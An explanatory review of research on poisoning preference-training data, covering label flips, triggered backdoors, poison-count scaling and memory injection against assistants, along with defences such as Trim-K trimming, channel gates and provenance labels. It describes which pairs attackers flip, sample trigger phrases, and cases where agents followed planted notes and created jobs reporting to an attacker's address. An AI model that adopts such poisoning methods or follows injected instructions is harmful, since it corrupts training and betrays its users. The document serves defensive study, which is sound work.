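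However, the attacker needs the whole dataset and enough computing power to train a clean copy of the model. They also need to know which model the operator will train, because the influential pairs differ between models. The highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use an open model to choose pairs for a closed one, but they measured only the overlap and did not try such an attack.

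The attacker must also be able to change prompts to add the trigger, which a labelling firm normally can't do. Without a trigger, the flipped labels have to make the model harmful in general, while all the correctly labelled pairs train it not to be. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the pairs by score, they had to flip 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. They call this impractical and recommend checking that nobody has tampered with the prompts.

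Nova's owner stores the pairs in a text file, so anyone who has broken into the computer might easily get access to them. But half a percent of a 50-pair batch is a quarter of a pair, and 212 poisoned pairs would fill more than four batches. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many flips a household assistant would withstand.

### Why a flip has a fixed effect in a simple model

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in a log-linear model, which is much simpler than a chatbot. In this model, a fixed list of numerical features, ψ, describes each prompt together with an answer, and training adjusts only θ, which contains one weight per feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ), where θ·ψ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

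Let v be the *feature difference*, the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. In the log-linear model, the bracket in DPO's training step is simply v. The gradient of the loss points in the opposite direction from the training step, so for the original pair it is

g = −β × σ(−m) × v

Flipping the label reverses the signs of both v and m:

g_flipped = −β × σ(m) × (−v) = β × σ(m) × v

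The change is therefore

g_flipped − g = β × [σ(m) + σ(−m)] × v = β × v

because the two weights, σ(m) and σ(−m), always add up to one. The feature difference v never changes either, so the effect of a flip is the same at every stage of training.

It may then seem puzzling that choosing pairs by margin helped Pathmanathan and colleagues. The log-linear model suggests a reason. If θ_ref stands for the reference model's weights, the margin is

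m = β × (θ − θ_ref)·v

A pair has a large margin if its feature difference is large and points in the direction that clean training moved the weights. Flipping that pair pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Selecting pairs by DPO score therefore finds the flips that best undo clean training, which suits an attacker who wants to reverse safety training but may work poorly for one with a different aim.

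### From flipped labels to a sum of vectors

Because the effects are fixed, an attacker can add them up before training begins. Training converges where the gradients of all the pairs and of a penalty for moving away from the reference weights sum to zero. At the weights the attacker wants, this sum is not zero for the clean data. The attack succeeds if the vectors β × v for the flipped pairs cancel it. The attacker therefore has to find the fewest vectors, from a list fixed by the dataset, that add up to a given total.

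Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and for some targets no set exists. The features are scaled so that no feature difference is longer than 2, so one flip can cancel at most 2β of the remaining gradient. If β is 0.1 and that gradient has length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips.

The calculation holds the remaining gradient fixed, so this minimum rises as β falls. In practice, most of that gradient contains the same factor β and shrinks with it, so the formula doesn't contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that a low β doesn't protect the model.

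The directions of the vectors matter as well as their lengths. If no vector is longer than B, and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two of them (from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel), then K flips can cancel a gradient no longer than

B × √( K + μ × K × (K − 1) )

When B is 1, a hundred flips can cancel a length of at most 10 if all the vectors are perpendicular, 46 if μ is 0.2, and 100 if all are parallel. A varied dataset is therefore harder to attack than a repetitive one. If the remaining gradient is longer than the limit, no set of K flips can succeed. A defender could use this result to rule out an attack, but would first have to guess the attacker's target.

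The experiments on real data were small. In one, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* used 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. Its target was the model that flipping seven particular labels would produce, and the search algorithms found exactly those seven. The retrained model was at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the cleanly trained model. Seven flips in 50 would be a plausible attack on one of Nova's batches, but this target was chosen to be reachable with seven flips, and most things an attacker might want to teach a model may not be.

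Large datasets give attackers another advantage. In a log-linear model, the labels affect the result only through their combined effect on the features, so if there are far more pairs than features, many different sets of flips produce the same model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. It uses this redundancy to look for a smaller set of flips with the same combined effect.

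They then trained three language models in full with DPO, although the theory assumes fixed features. The method reduced the number of flips needed by 8% to 13% with 73,907 pairs, and by 20% to 30% with 160,800 pairs. The reduced attacks still lengthened the answers, but often by less. On the larger dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. On a dataset of only 3,820 pairs, the method did not reduce the flips at all, because the models had more features than there were training pairs. For the same reason, it would not help someone attacking a household assistant with 50 pairs.

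The identity is only partly useful for real language models. The two weights still add up to one, but the bracket they multiply changes as the model learns, rather than being a fixed feature difference. An attacker can calculate a flip's effect at any given moment but can't simply add up the effects in advance.

### Attackers who can only add pairs

A user who types false corrections can add new preference pairs but can't flip anyone else's labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many new pairs such an attacker would need to steer a log-linear model to a chosen target. It assumes a very capable attacker, who knows all the existing data and can write a pair of answers with any desired feature difference.

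For DPO, they prove that the attacker must add at least

2 × ⌈ λ × (d − t)² / 0.557 ⌉ − n

pairs. Here d is the distance between the target weights and the reference weights, t is how far from the target the attacker is willing to end up, λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference, and n is the number of existing pairs. The half-brackets mean rounding up. If d is 10, t is 0 and λ is 1, the minimum is 360 − n. With no existing data the attacker needs 360 pairs, and with 100 existing pairs at least 260.

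Honest data lowers the minimum because the formula has to allow for existing pairs that happen to favour the attacker's target. Once there are 360 of them, the minimum falls to zero and no longer rules anything out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result is informative only if the dataset is small or the target is far from the reference.

They also prove that a certain number of added pairs is always sufficient, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the existing dataset. The proof doesn't rule out that fewer pairs would be enough, so *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* overstates the result when it cites it as showing that an attacker needs that many. An attacker who can only add pairs may need many of them when the honest dataset is large, but this theory does not prove it.

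Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model, but Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be more robust. Both could be right, because they study different attacks. In the first, the attacker designs pairs freely, while in the second, the attacker flips the labels of selected pairs and adds a trigger. The theoretical comparison also relies on the minimum above, so it is uninformative when there are many honest pairs.

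### Trim-K: discarding the pairs that could do the most damage

Defenders can also use the flip identity, because the length of β × v doesn't depend on which answer is labelled as chosen. An operator can calculate how much damage flipping any pair could do without knowing whether somebody has already flipped it. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai built a defence on this fact in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their earlier work produced the identity and the attacks based on it.

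The operator first chooses K, an upper limit on how many labels an attacker might have flipped. *Trim-K* calculates the impact score β × |v| for each pair, where |v| is the length of the feature difference, removes the K pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to the top K. The pair with rank r, counting from the highest score, gets the weight

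w = e^( −(K + 1 − r) / τ ) for r ≤ K, and 1 for all other pairs

In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and the constant τ was 20,000. The highest-scoring pair therefore had a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K had a weight of 0.30, and the last pair in the top K had a weight of almost 1. Neither method is designed to identify which labels are false.

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for every possible choice of up to K flips. Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest impact score that remains after trimming. Then the gradient in Trim-K training differs from the gradient in ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

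trimming bias + K × δ / (N − K)

The trimming bias is the change caused by discarding pairs, which occurs even if no labels were flipped. The second term is the largest change the remaining flips can cause. If training also stays within a limited region around the reference, the final weights can't drift arbitrarily far from the clean ones, however long training lasts.

Yang and colleagues show that the trimming bias is at most (K × δ + S) / N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. This is a weak guarantee for Trim-K, because the limit is never lower than the one for ordinary DPO with no defence. By the flip identity, K flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S / N. Trimming can still help if the discarded pairs resemble the others and the actual bias is much smaller than its limit. This depends on the data, so the evidence for the defence is mainly experimental.

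Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. A small, frozen language model turned each prompt and answer into 384 features, and training adjusted only the 384 weights. The table shows how far each trained model's probabilities over 100 possible answers were from those of a model trained with DPO on clean data. The "anchored" versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference weights.

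| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Anchored DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Anchored Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Anchored Soft-Trim-K | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K works very well if the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes, but against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the 48,000 highest-impact pairs, so Trim-K discarded 27,768 honest pairs and kept as many flipped ones. Anchoring provided most of the protection in that test, and trimming added a little more. For comparison, Yang and colleagues included two existing methods designed for changes in the population of users, which did slightly better still, at 0.103 and 0.107.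 A correction for random label errors, which had been the best method against random flips, did worst against the targeted attack, at 1.079.

Smaller attacks are more relevant to most operators, and against these the defence can do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each, this time comparing the models' probabilities for only two answers per prompt. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO's distance from the clean model was between 0.071 and 0.120, and anchored Trim-K reduced it to between 0.030 and 0.071. With 5% flipped, DPO's distance was between 0.010 and 0.015, but anchored Trim-K increased it to between 0.024 and 0.039.

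Choosing K is also difficult. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that kept the model closest to a clean one on held-out pairs. For plain Trim-K, the best choice was to remove nothing in eight of nine runs. A real operator wouldn't have a clean model to compare with and would have to guess K. The guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low, and the operator throws away honest data if it is too high. When Yang and colleagues ran the defences on clean data with K set to 48,000, the distance from normal training was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

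None of these experiments trained a whole language model or included a trigger, so it is unknown whether trimming would have stopped the backdoor that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted. Yang and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear model on the same kind of features. With 30% of labels flipped, the distance from the clean model was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for anchored Trim-K. Recalculating the impact scores during training reduced the distance for anchored Trim-K to 0.106.

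Trimming may discard some of the most useful honest pairs. A high impact score means the two answers have very different features, as they would if the assistant had thoroughly rewritten a poor answer after a complaint. Replacing Canberra with Sydney changes only one word, so that pair would probably have a low score. Trimming a household's corrections by impact could therefore remove the careful rewrites and keep the false answer about Australia's capital.

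## Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench: how the effect grows with the amount of poison

Flipping a label can only reverse a preference already in the dataset, but an attacker who writes whole pairs can add new material, such as praise for a company that the original answers never mentioned. Public preference datasets make this practical because developers download them and are unlikely to read every entry.

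### Teaching a model to praise Coca-Cola

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably in its ordinary answers. They ran 24 attacks, none of which needed a trigger, covering every combination of six subjects (including Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell and refugees), two sentiments and two datasets.

Baumgärtner and colleagues built the poisoned pairs by having PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, rewrite good answers to mention the name with the intended sentiment. If the aim was to praise Coca-Cola, at least half of the pairs ranked one of these rewritten answers above an answer that annotators had already rejected. The remaining pairs trained the reward model to favour the intended sentiment. Some ranked praise for the company above criticism of it, and others ranked a poor answer that didn't mention the company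 above one that criticised it. Without these remaining pairs, the reward model learned to favour any mention of the name, and it scored even hostile mentions above the annotators' preferred answers at least 98% of the time on average.

Best-of-Venom added 3,500 poisoned pairs to about 349,000 from the Stanford dataset (1%) and 2,000 to about 44,000 from Anthropic's (4.6%). It trained with a separate reward model instead of DPO. A language model with 11 billion weights first learned to imitate the chosen answers, including the poisoned ones, while the reward model learned from the pairs. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one the reward model rated highest. The table shows how often four of the targets appeared with the intended sentiment as this process repeated.

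| Target and dataset | After imitation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise Coca-Cola (Anthropic) | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Criticise Shell (Anthropic) | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Criticise Pfizer (Anthropic) | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Praise refugees (Stanford) | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rate kept rising and reached at least 10% by the third round, and 18 of the 24 attacks met this standard. Criticism was harder to teach than praise, and all six attempts to teach praise on the Anthropic data ended at 99.5% or higher.

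Choosing among 32 answers explains much of the growth. If 7.9% of answers praise Coca-Cola, and the answers are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 32 does, so a poisoned reward model can nearly always pick one. At 0.6%, the chance is only about 18%. Every attack that started with a rate above 5.3% succeeded.

Halving the number of poisoned pairs in the Anthropic data from 2,000 to 1,000 barely changed how often the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the annotators' favourite, which fell from 88% to 86%. But its accuracy in preferring the intended sentiment to the opposite one fell from 92% to 58%, barely better than guessing. It evidently takes fewer examples to teach the model to prefer poisoned answers than to teach it which sentiment to prefer. Even with 2,000 poisoned pairs, the model's accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72%, so an ordinary test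 would not have exposed the attack.

### What happens when the attacker halves the poison

A model that mentions Coca-Cola in almost every answer makes the attack easy to notice. In *PoisonBench* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues hid their attacks behind a trigger, the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They used DPO to train 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

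In one attack, GPT-4o mini inserted the word Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration into the chosen answers of 4,824 of 160,800 Anthropic pairs (3%). The other attack flipped the labels of 3,098 of 61,966 UltraFeedback pairs (5%). To make the flips hard to spot, Fu and colleagues selected pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in one quality, such as helpfulness.

The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four words, it raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5 14B. The effect could also vary widely between words in the same model. In Llama 3 8B, the increase was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. The flipped labels lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, but honesty by no more than 12.

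Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase in mentions was 8 points at 0.5 billion weights, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. The wording of the trigger could matter more than size. When Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with "SUDO", the increase in Tesla mentions in Llama 3 8B rose from 6 to 97 points. The poison rate is therefore a poor predictor of the effect unless one also knows the trigger and the target.

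Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly *log-linear* relation, in which the logarithm of the effect rises in a straight line with the poison rate. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the line is

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2. The next table compares this with an effect that is simply proportional to the poison.

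| Poison rate | Mentions, log-linear | Mentions, if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.52% | 2.2% |
| 0.75% | 0.18% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 0 |

An attacker who halves the poison from 3% to 1.5% therefore loses almost nine-tenths of the effect. In Phi-2, a smaller model, the same cut loses about three-quarters. These lines cast doubt on Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. At a rate of 0.5%, or 804 pairs, the formula predicts that Llama 3 8B would mention Tesla in 0.12% of answers, only twice as often as with no poison.

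However, the lines are too rough for an operator to rely on when deciding how much poison is tolerable. The line for Trump in Llama 3 8B predicts that 189% of answers will mention him at a poison rate of 3%, which is impossible, and the line for Tesla in Qwen1.5 14B predicts 6.5% where the measured figure was 65%.

Changing the training loss helped only a little. Fu and colleagues repeated the label-flipping attack on Llama 2 7B and averaged the damage to helpfulness and harmlessness. The average was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant designed for datasets with flipped labels. It was lowest, at 22.7 points, with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. But IPO also left the model further from a cleanly trained one when the trigger was absent.

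A filter that kept only the tenth of the pairs with the highest instruction-following scores did much better, cutting the loss of helpfulness in Llama 3 8B from 48.0 to 8.4 points. A comparison with a random tenth would have been useful, because discarding 90% of the data also removes most of the poison. Checking the finished model's answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, barely reduced the loss, to 47.5 points, probably because unhelpful answers aren't unsafe.

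Fu and colleagues also removed a backdoor after it had been planted. Training the model on triggered prompts with normal answers reduced mentions of Trump from 7,397 in 8,552 answers to 18, but the defender has to know the trigger. Another method marked the poisoned answers as rejected and reduced the mentions to zero, but the defender has to have found the poisoned pairs. This second method may also have overcorrected, since a clean model mentioned him 36 times.

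Even a large amount of poison can have a limited effect on what a model trained with DPO writes. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the pairs to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. After training, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B preferred the poisoned answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. But Pythia expressed the negative view in only 30% of its answers to new prompts, and Qwen in only 7%. Hilel and colleagues found a similar gap between preferring a false claim and writing it.

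### Share or count

The poison rates in PoisonBench can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two on a large scale by holding one fixed and changing the other, and concluded that the number matters most.

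Their largest experiments were on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

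The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of an assistant that learns from its users, although they used supervised examples and not preference pairs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%. In another experiment, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

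success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples to reach a 50% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and only about 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

The two views imply opposite things for small and large operators. The table uses the 3% from PoisonBench for the share, and for the count it extends the Llama formula beyond the sizes tested.

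| If the effect depends on | Home assistant with 50 pairs | Provider with a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The share (3%) | 2 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
| The count (50% success) | about 13 pairs, or 26% | about 21 pairs, or 0.002% |

The provider's size protects it if the effect depends on the share of preference pairs that are poisoned. But if the effect depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the provider is the easier target, because an attacker can hide 21 pairs among a million far more easily than 13 among 50.

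Neither number is a safe limit. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. They also suspect that a model has to encounter the poison in a certain number of separate training steps. At 32 examples per step, as in their Llama experiments, one pass through 50 pairs takes only two steps.

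The kind of clean data matters too. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The data they increased between runs were harmless instructions, which contradict neither kind of example. So the result shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor. Similarly, 100 poisoned examples still worked among 10,000 clean ones in the LLM Hypnosis experiments. Honest users are unlikely to type the attacker's trigger, so their conversations will usually be unrelated in this sense, however many there are.

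For a falsehood without a trigger, Qu and colleagues' calculation suggests that the share of false pairs about that one question determines the outcome. The number 13 comes from a backdoor, so it offers little reassurance to a household with no other pair about the question. The share also mattered in the Phantom Transfer experiments, which is another reason not to treat a constant count as a general rule.

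The variety of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In one of Wu and colleagues' supervised experiments, 100 separately written poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 taught a model to label texts about AI as negative at least 99% of the time. When they made 200 examples by repeating or paraphrasing about 50 originals, the success rate stayed below 8%. They suggest that the originals covered too little of the subject. An attacker probably can't change a model's attitude to a whole topic by typing the same correction repeatedly, though repetition might be enough to change its answer to a single question.

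### Poison in two stages of training

Most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the data for the two stages may come from different places. The supervised stage can be more vulnerable. When Fu and colleagues moved their word-insertion attack from the preference data to the supervised data, the average increase in mentions in Phi-2 rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points. But later training can weaken earlier poison. Souly and colleagues considerably weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 50 to 100 examples that directly contradicted it.

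Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages. They wanted the model to comply with harmful requests that ended with the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." In the supervised data, they replaced refusals with harmful answers, and in the preference data they added the phrase and flipped the labels. The results for Qwen3 1.7B after both stages were:

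| Poisoned refusals in the supervised data | Poisoned preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the refusals gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% immediately after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO on clean preference data then suppressed it completely. The backdoor returned when the preference data also contained a little poison.

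Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different totals. There were 4,500 refusals, so 0.5% is only about 22 examples. If they used all 42,537 pairs in the dataset, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on preferences alone about 640. Splitting the poison was therefore even more efficient than the percentages suggest. The attack on preferences alone still succeeded 92.8% of the time, so it doesn't look harmless.

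The case for checking both stages together is stronger with RLHF. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, and clean RLHF suppressed the backdoor from the supervised stage. Together, the two attacks succeeded on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but failed on the model with 1.7 billion, even when 10% of the reward model's data was poisoned.

A developer who tests each dataset separately, with clean data in the other stage, could therefore approve both and still produce a compromised model. Testing the finished model is better, but a developer usually won't know which phrase to type, whereas Sanderson and colleagues did. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the data for the two stages from different sources, because a clean reward model seldom picked the poisoned answers unless most answers already contained the target. That advice fails if one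 attacker can reach both sources.

Two attackers who don't coordinate are less of a problem. When Sanderson and colleagues used different triggers in the supervised and preference stages, both triggers made Llama 3 8B's answers worse, but the supervised one had only a small effect after DPO. A clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the supervised trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. Using both triggers was about as bad as using the preference trigger alone.

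Clean preference training may not always suppress an earlier backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left a trigger that still worked on 24.2% of prompts after DPO and 20.0% after a further round of reinforcement learning. The trigger counted as working on a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At poison rates of 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the training. DPO may have been so effective in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment because their clean pairs taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the backdoor.

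The owner of a home assistant usually starts from a downloaded model and can inspect only the pairs that the assistant adds. If the model already contains a suppressed backdoor, fewer poisoned pairs might be enough to bring it back. But even the smallest share of poisoned preference pairs in the table, 0.5%, would be about 213 pairs, and that attack worked only because the same attacker had planted the same trigger earlier.

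## Restricting which channels may contribute: what tests of source labels show

The owner of a home assistant can't easily find a backdoor in a downloaded model, but can decide whose conversations the assistant learns from. A channel gate enforces that decision before training. It checks only how a message arrived, so making a lie more convincing doesn't help it pass.

Filters based on content lack this advantage. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested one in Aegis, open-source software from Karunanidhi's company that stores memories for AI assistants. The filter caught 83.2% of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs and flagged only 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Karunanidhi then had a model write 360 short exchanges that gave false answers to questions, such as the wrong number of Spotify playlists for a user. The filter let all 360 into the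 memory. The wording of a false number doesn't show that it is false, and the memory would be unnecessary if the filter already had the right number.

Suppose an assistant has collected 1,000 preference pairs, five of which are poisoned. It collected 700 of the pairs from its owner's private chat and 300 from a group chat. Four of the poisoned pairs came from the group chat. The fifth came from the private chat, where the owner pasted in a correction from a web page without realising that somebody had planted it there. A gate that admits only pairs from the private chat leaves one poisoned pair among 700, so the poison rate falls from 0.5% to 0.14%.

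The gate does not remove the pasted pair and may make it more effective. If three people in the group had corrected the same falsehood, the gate would discard their corrections and leave the false pair unopposed. It discards 296 honest pairs in total, about 30% of the honest data.

### The gates that companies already have

Large companies restrict the channels they train on too. Under their late-2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could by default train on conversations from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not on those of business customers. Consumers could opt out, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, rating an answer could still make the conversation available for training.

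The companies presented these rules as protection for private and confidential data, not as a defence against poisoning. They would be an odd defence, because they allow data from the channel that a stranger can join most easily. Anyone can open a free account, whereas a business account usually comes with a contract and a payment record. The rules also treat all consumers alike, unlike the trust scores that researchers tested for BlenderBot. The owner of a home assistant such as Nova usually knows its users and could set much stricter rules.

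### Labels for channel, person and device

The most closely related tests of source labels were on assistants' stored memory, the notes that an assistant saves and later reads back into its prompt. Applying their results to preference training is an inference. Memory is easier to protect in one respect, because an assistant can keep an untrusted note with its label and check the label each time before acting on the note. Training doesn't keep the label in the weights, so the software has to check a preference pair's source before adding the pair to the dataset.

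Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe an attack that would get past a simple check on the channel. An attacker emails the owner of an OpenClaw assistant a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address the attacker controls. The assistant saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks the assistant to set up the health check from that email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The check would allow this because the request came from the owner over a trusted channel.

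A warning in the prompt was not enough to prevent this. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed frontier model OpenClaw's standard security warning, the saved note inside markers showing that it came from outside, and the owner's request. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10.

Labels have more effect on other models. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions and planted 150 false facts or instructions for each model in the documents it read. In one condition, the notes had no labels. In another, labels showed the model whether each note came from the user or from outside. In a third, the software also blocked actions based on outside notes until the user approved them. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

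| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Motwani had the simulated user approve bad requests one time in ten, and those approvals accounted for all of the remaining 5% for Llama. Showing labels worked well for four of the models, but an operator can't know in advance how a new model will respond to them. Likewise, a source field in the training file of preference pairs gives no protection unless software uses it to drop pairs.

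Maloyan and Namiot put their gate in the software that carries out the model's actions. Each piece of data gets a label that identifies the channel, the person and the device. The owner lists the trusted combinations of person and device. Maloyan and Namiot argue against trusting a whole channel because some of the contacts on it may be untrustworthy. Anything the assistant writes inherits the labels of everything it has read in that session. If any of those labels is untrusted, the gate blocks consequential actions unless the owner approves the exact action on a separate device. Each approval works only once.

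They prove that, under seven assumptions, no action can get around these rules. One assumption is that every read and write passes through the labelling software. Their code passes 42 tests, including a simulated replay in which it blocks the health-check attack. They have not yet measured attack rates or how often the gate would interrupt legitimate work, and leave both to a later study.

For preference pairs, these labels would let an operator exclude other people's messages in a group chat while keeping the owner's. If the owner wrote 100 of the 300 group pairs in the example, all of them honest, the gate could keep those and discard 196 honest pairs instead of 296. A device label would also help if a child used the owner's account on a shared tablet. But the inheritance rule would be severe in training, because once the assistant opened a web page, every later pair from that session would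 carry the page's label.

### When the assistant rewrites outside text

Assistants seldom save outside text word for word, and a summary can hide where a claim came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this *provenance laundering*. In the paper's example, a web page contains an instruction for the assistant to resume a particular workflow when it sets up monitoring. The assistant saves this as "user workflow memory", and in a later session the instruction looks like one of the user's habits.

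The same thing could happen to a preference pair. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check its answer about the capital of Australia against a web page that says Sydney. The assistant changes its answer to Sydney, and the owner thanks it. The resulting pair comes from the private chat and contains only text the assistant wrote, even though the false claim came from a stranger's web page.

Xu and colleagues propose that a claim should have no more authority than its least trusted source, however the summary presents it. The software, not the model, records the source, and a gate blocks risky actions based on outside claims unless the user has confirmed them. They compared this approach with a filter that looks for unsafe content. The first three numeric columns show how often attacks succeeded.

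| Test | No defence | Content filter | Gate with source records | Legitimate tasks the filter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 invented attacks | 93% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 20 attacks on a test web server | 100% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 similar attacks, with memories written by Mistral 7B | 90% | 5% | 0% | 80% |

The gate blocked none of the legitimate tasks in these tests, but there were only 12 in the first test and five in each of the others. Also, every legitimate task came with a recorded confirmation from the user and no attack did, so a gate that checked for confirmations correctly was bound to separate them. The tests therefore show that the rule works if the records are right.

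Source records have to exist before the assistant writes its summary. In one test, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, and searching the finished summaries for signs of an outside source left that figure unchanged. When the model was made to mention the source in the summary, without a gate to enforce it, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks got through the gate. Deleting 20% of the source records let no attacks through, because the gate treats missing information as untrusted, but it cut the success rate on legitimate tasks to 81.4%.

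Digital signatures on each memory don't solve the problem either. As Ouyang and Hou (2026) explain in *Memlineage*, a signature can prove that the assistant wrote a summary, but not what the summary was based on. Their system therefore records which earlier entries influenced each new one and how strongly. An entry inherits an untrusted label if influence exceeds a threshold at every step from the outside source to that entry. In tests with three kinds of scripted attack, signatures alone stopped one, while tracking influence stopped all three.

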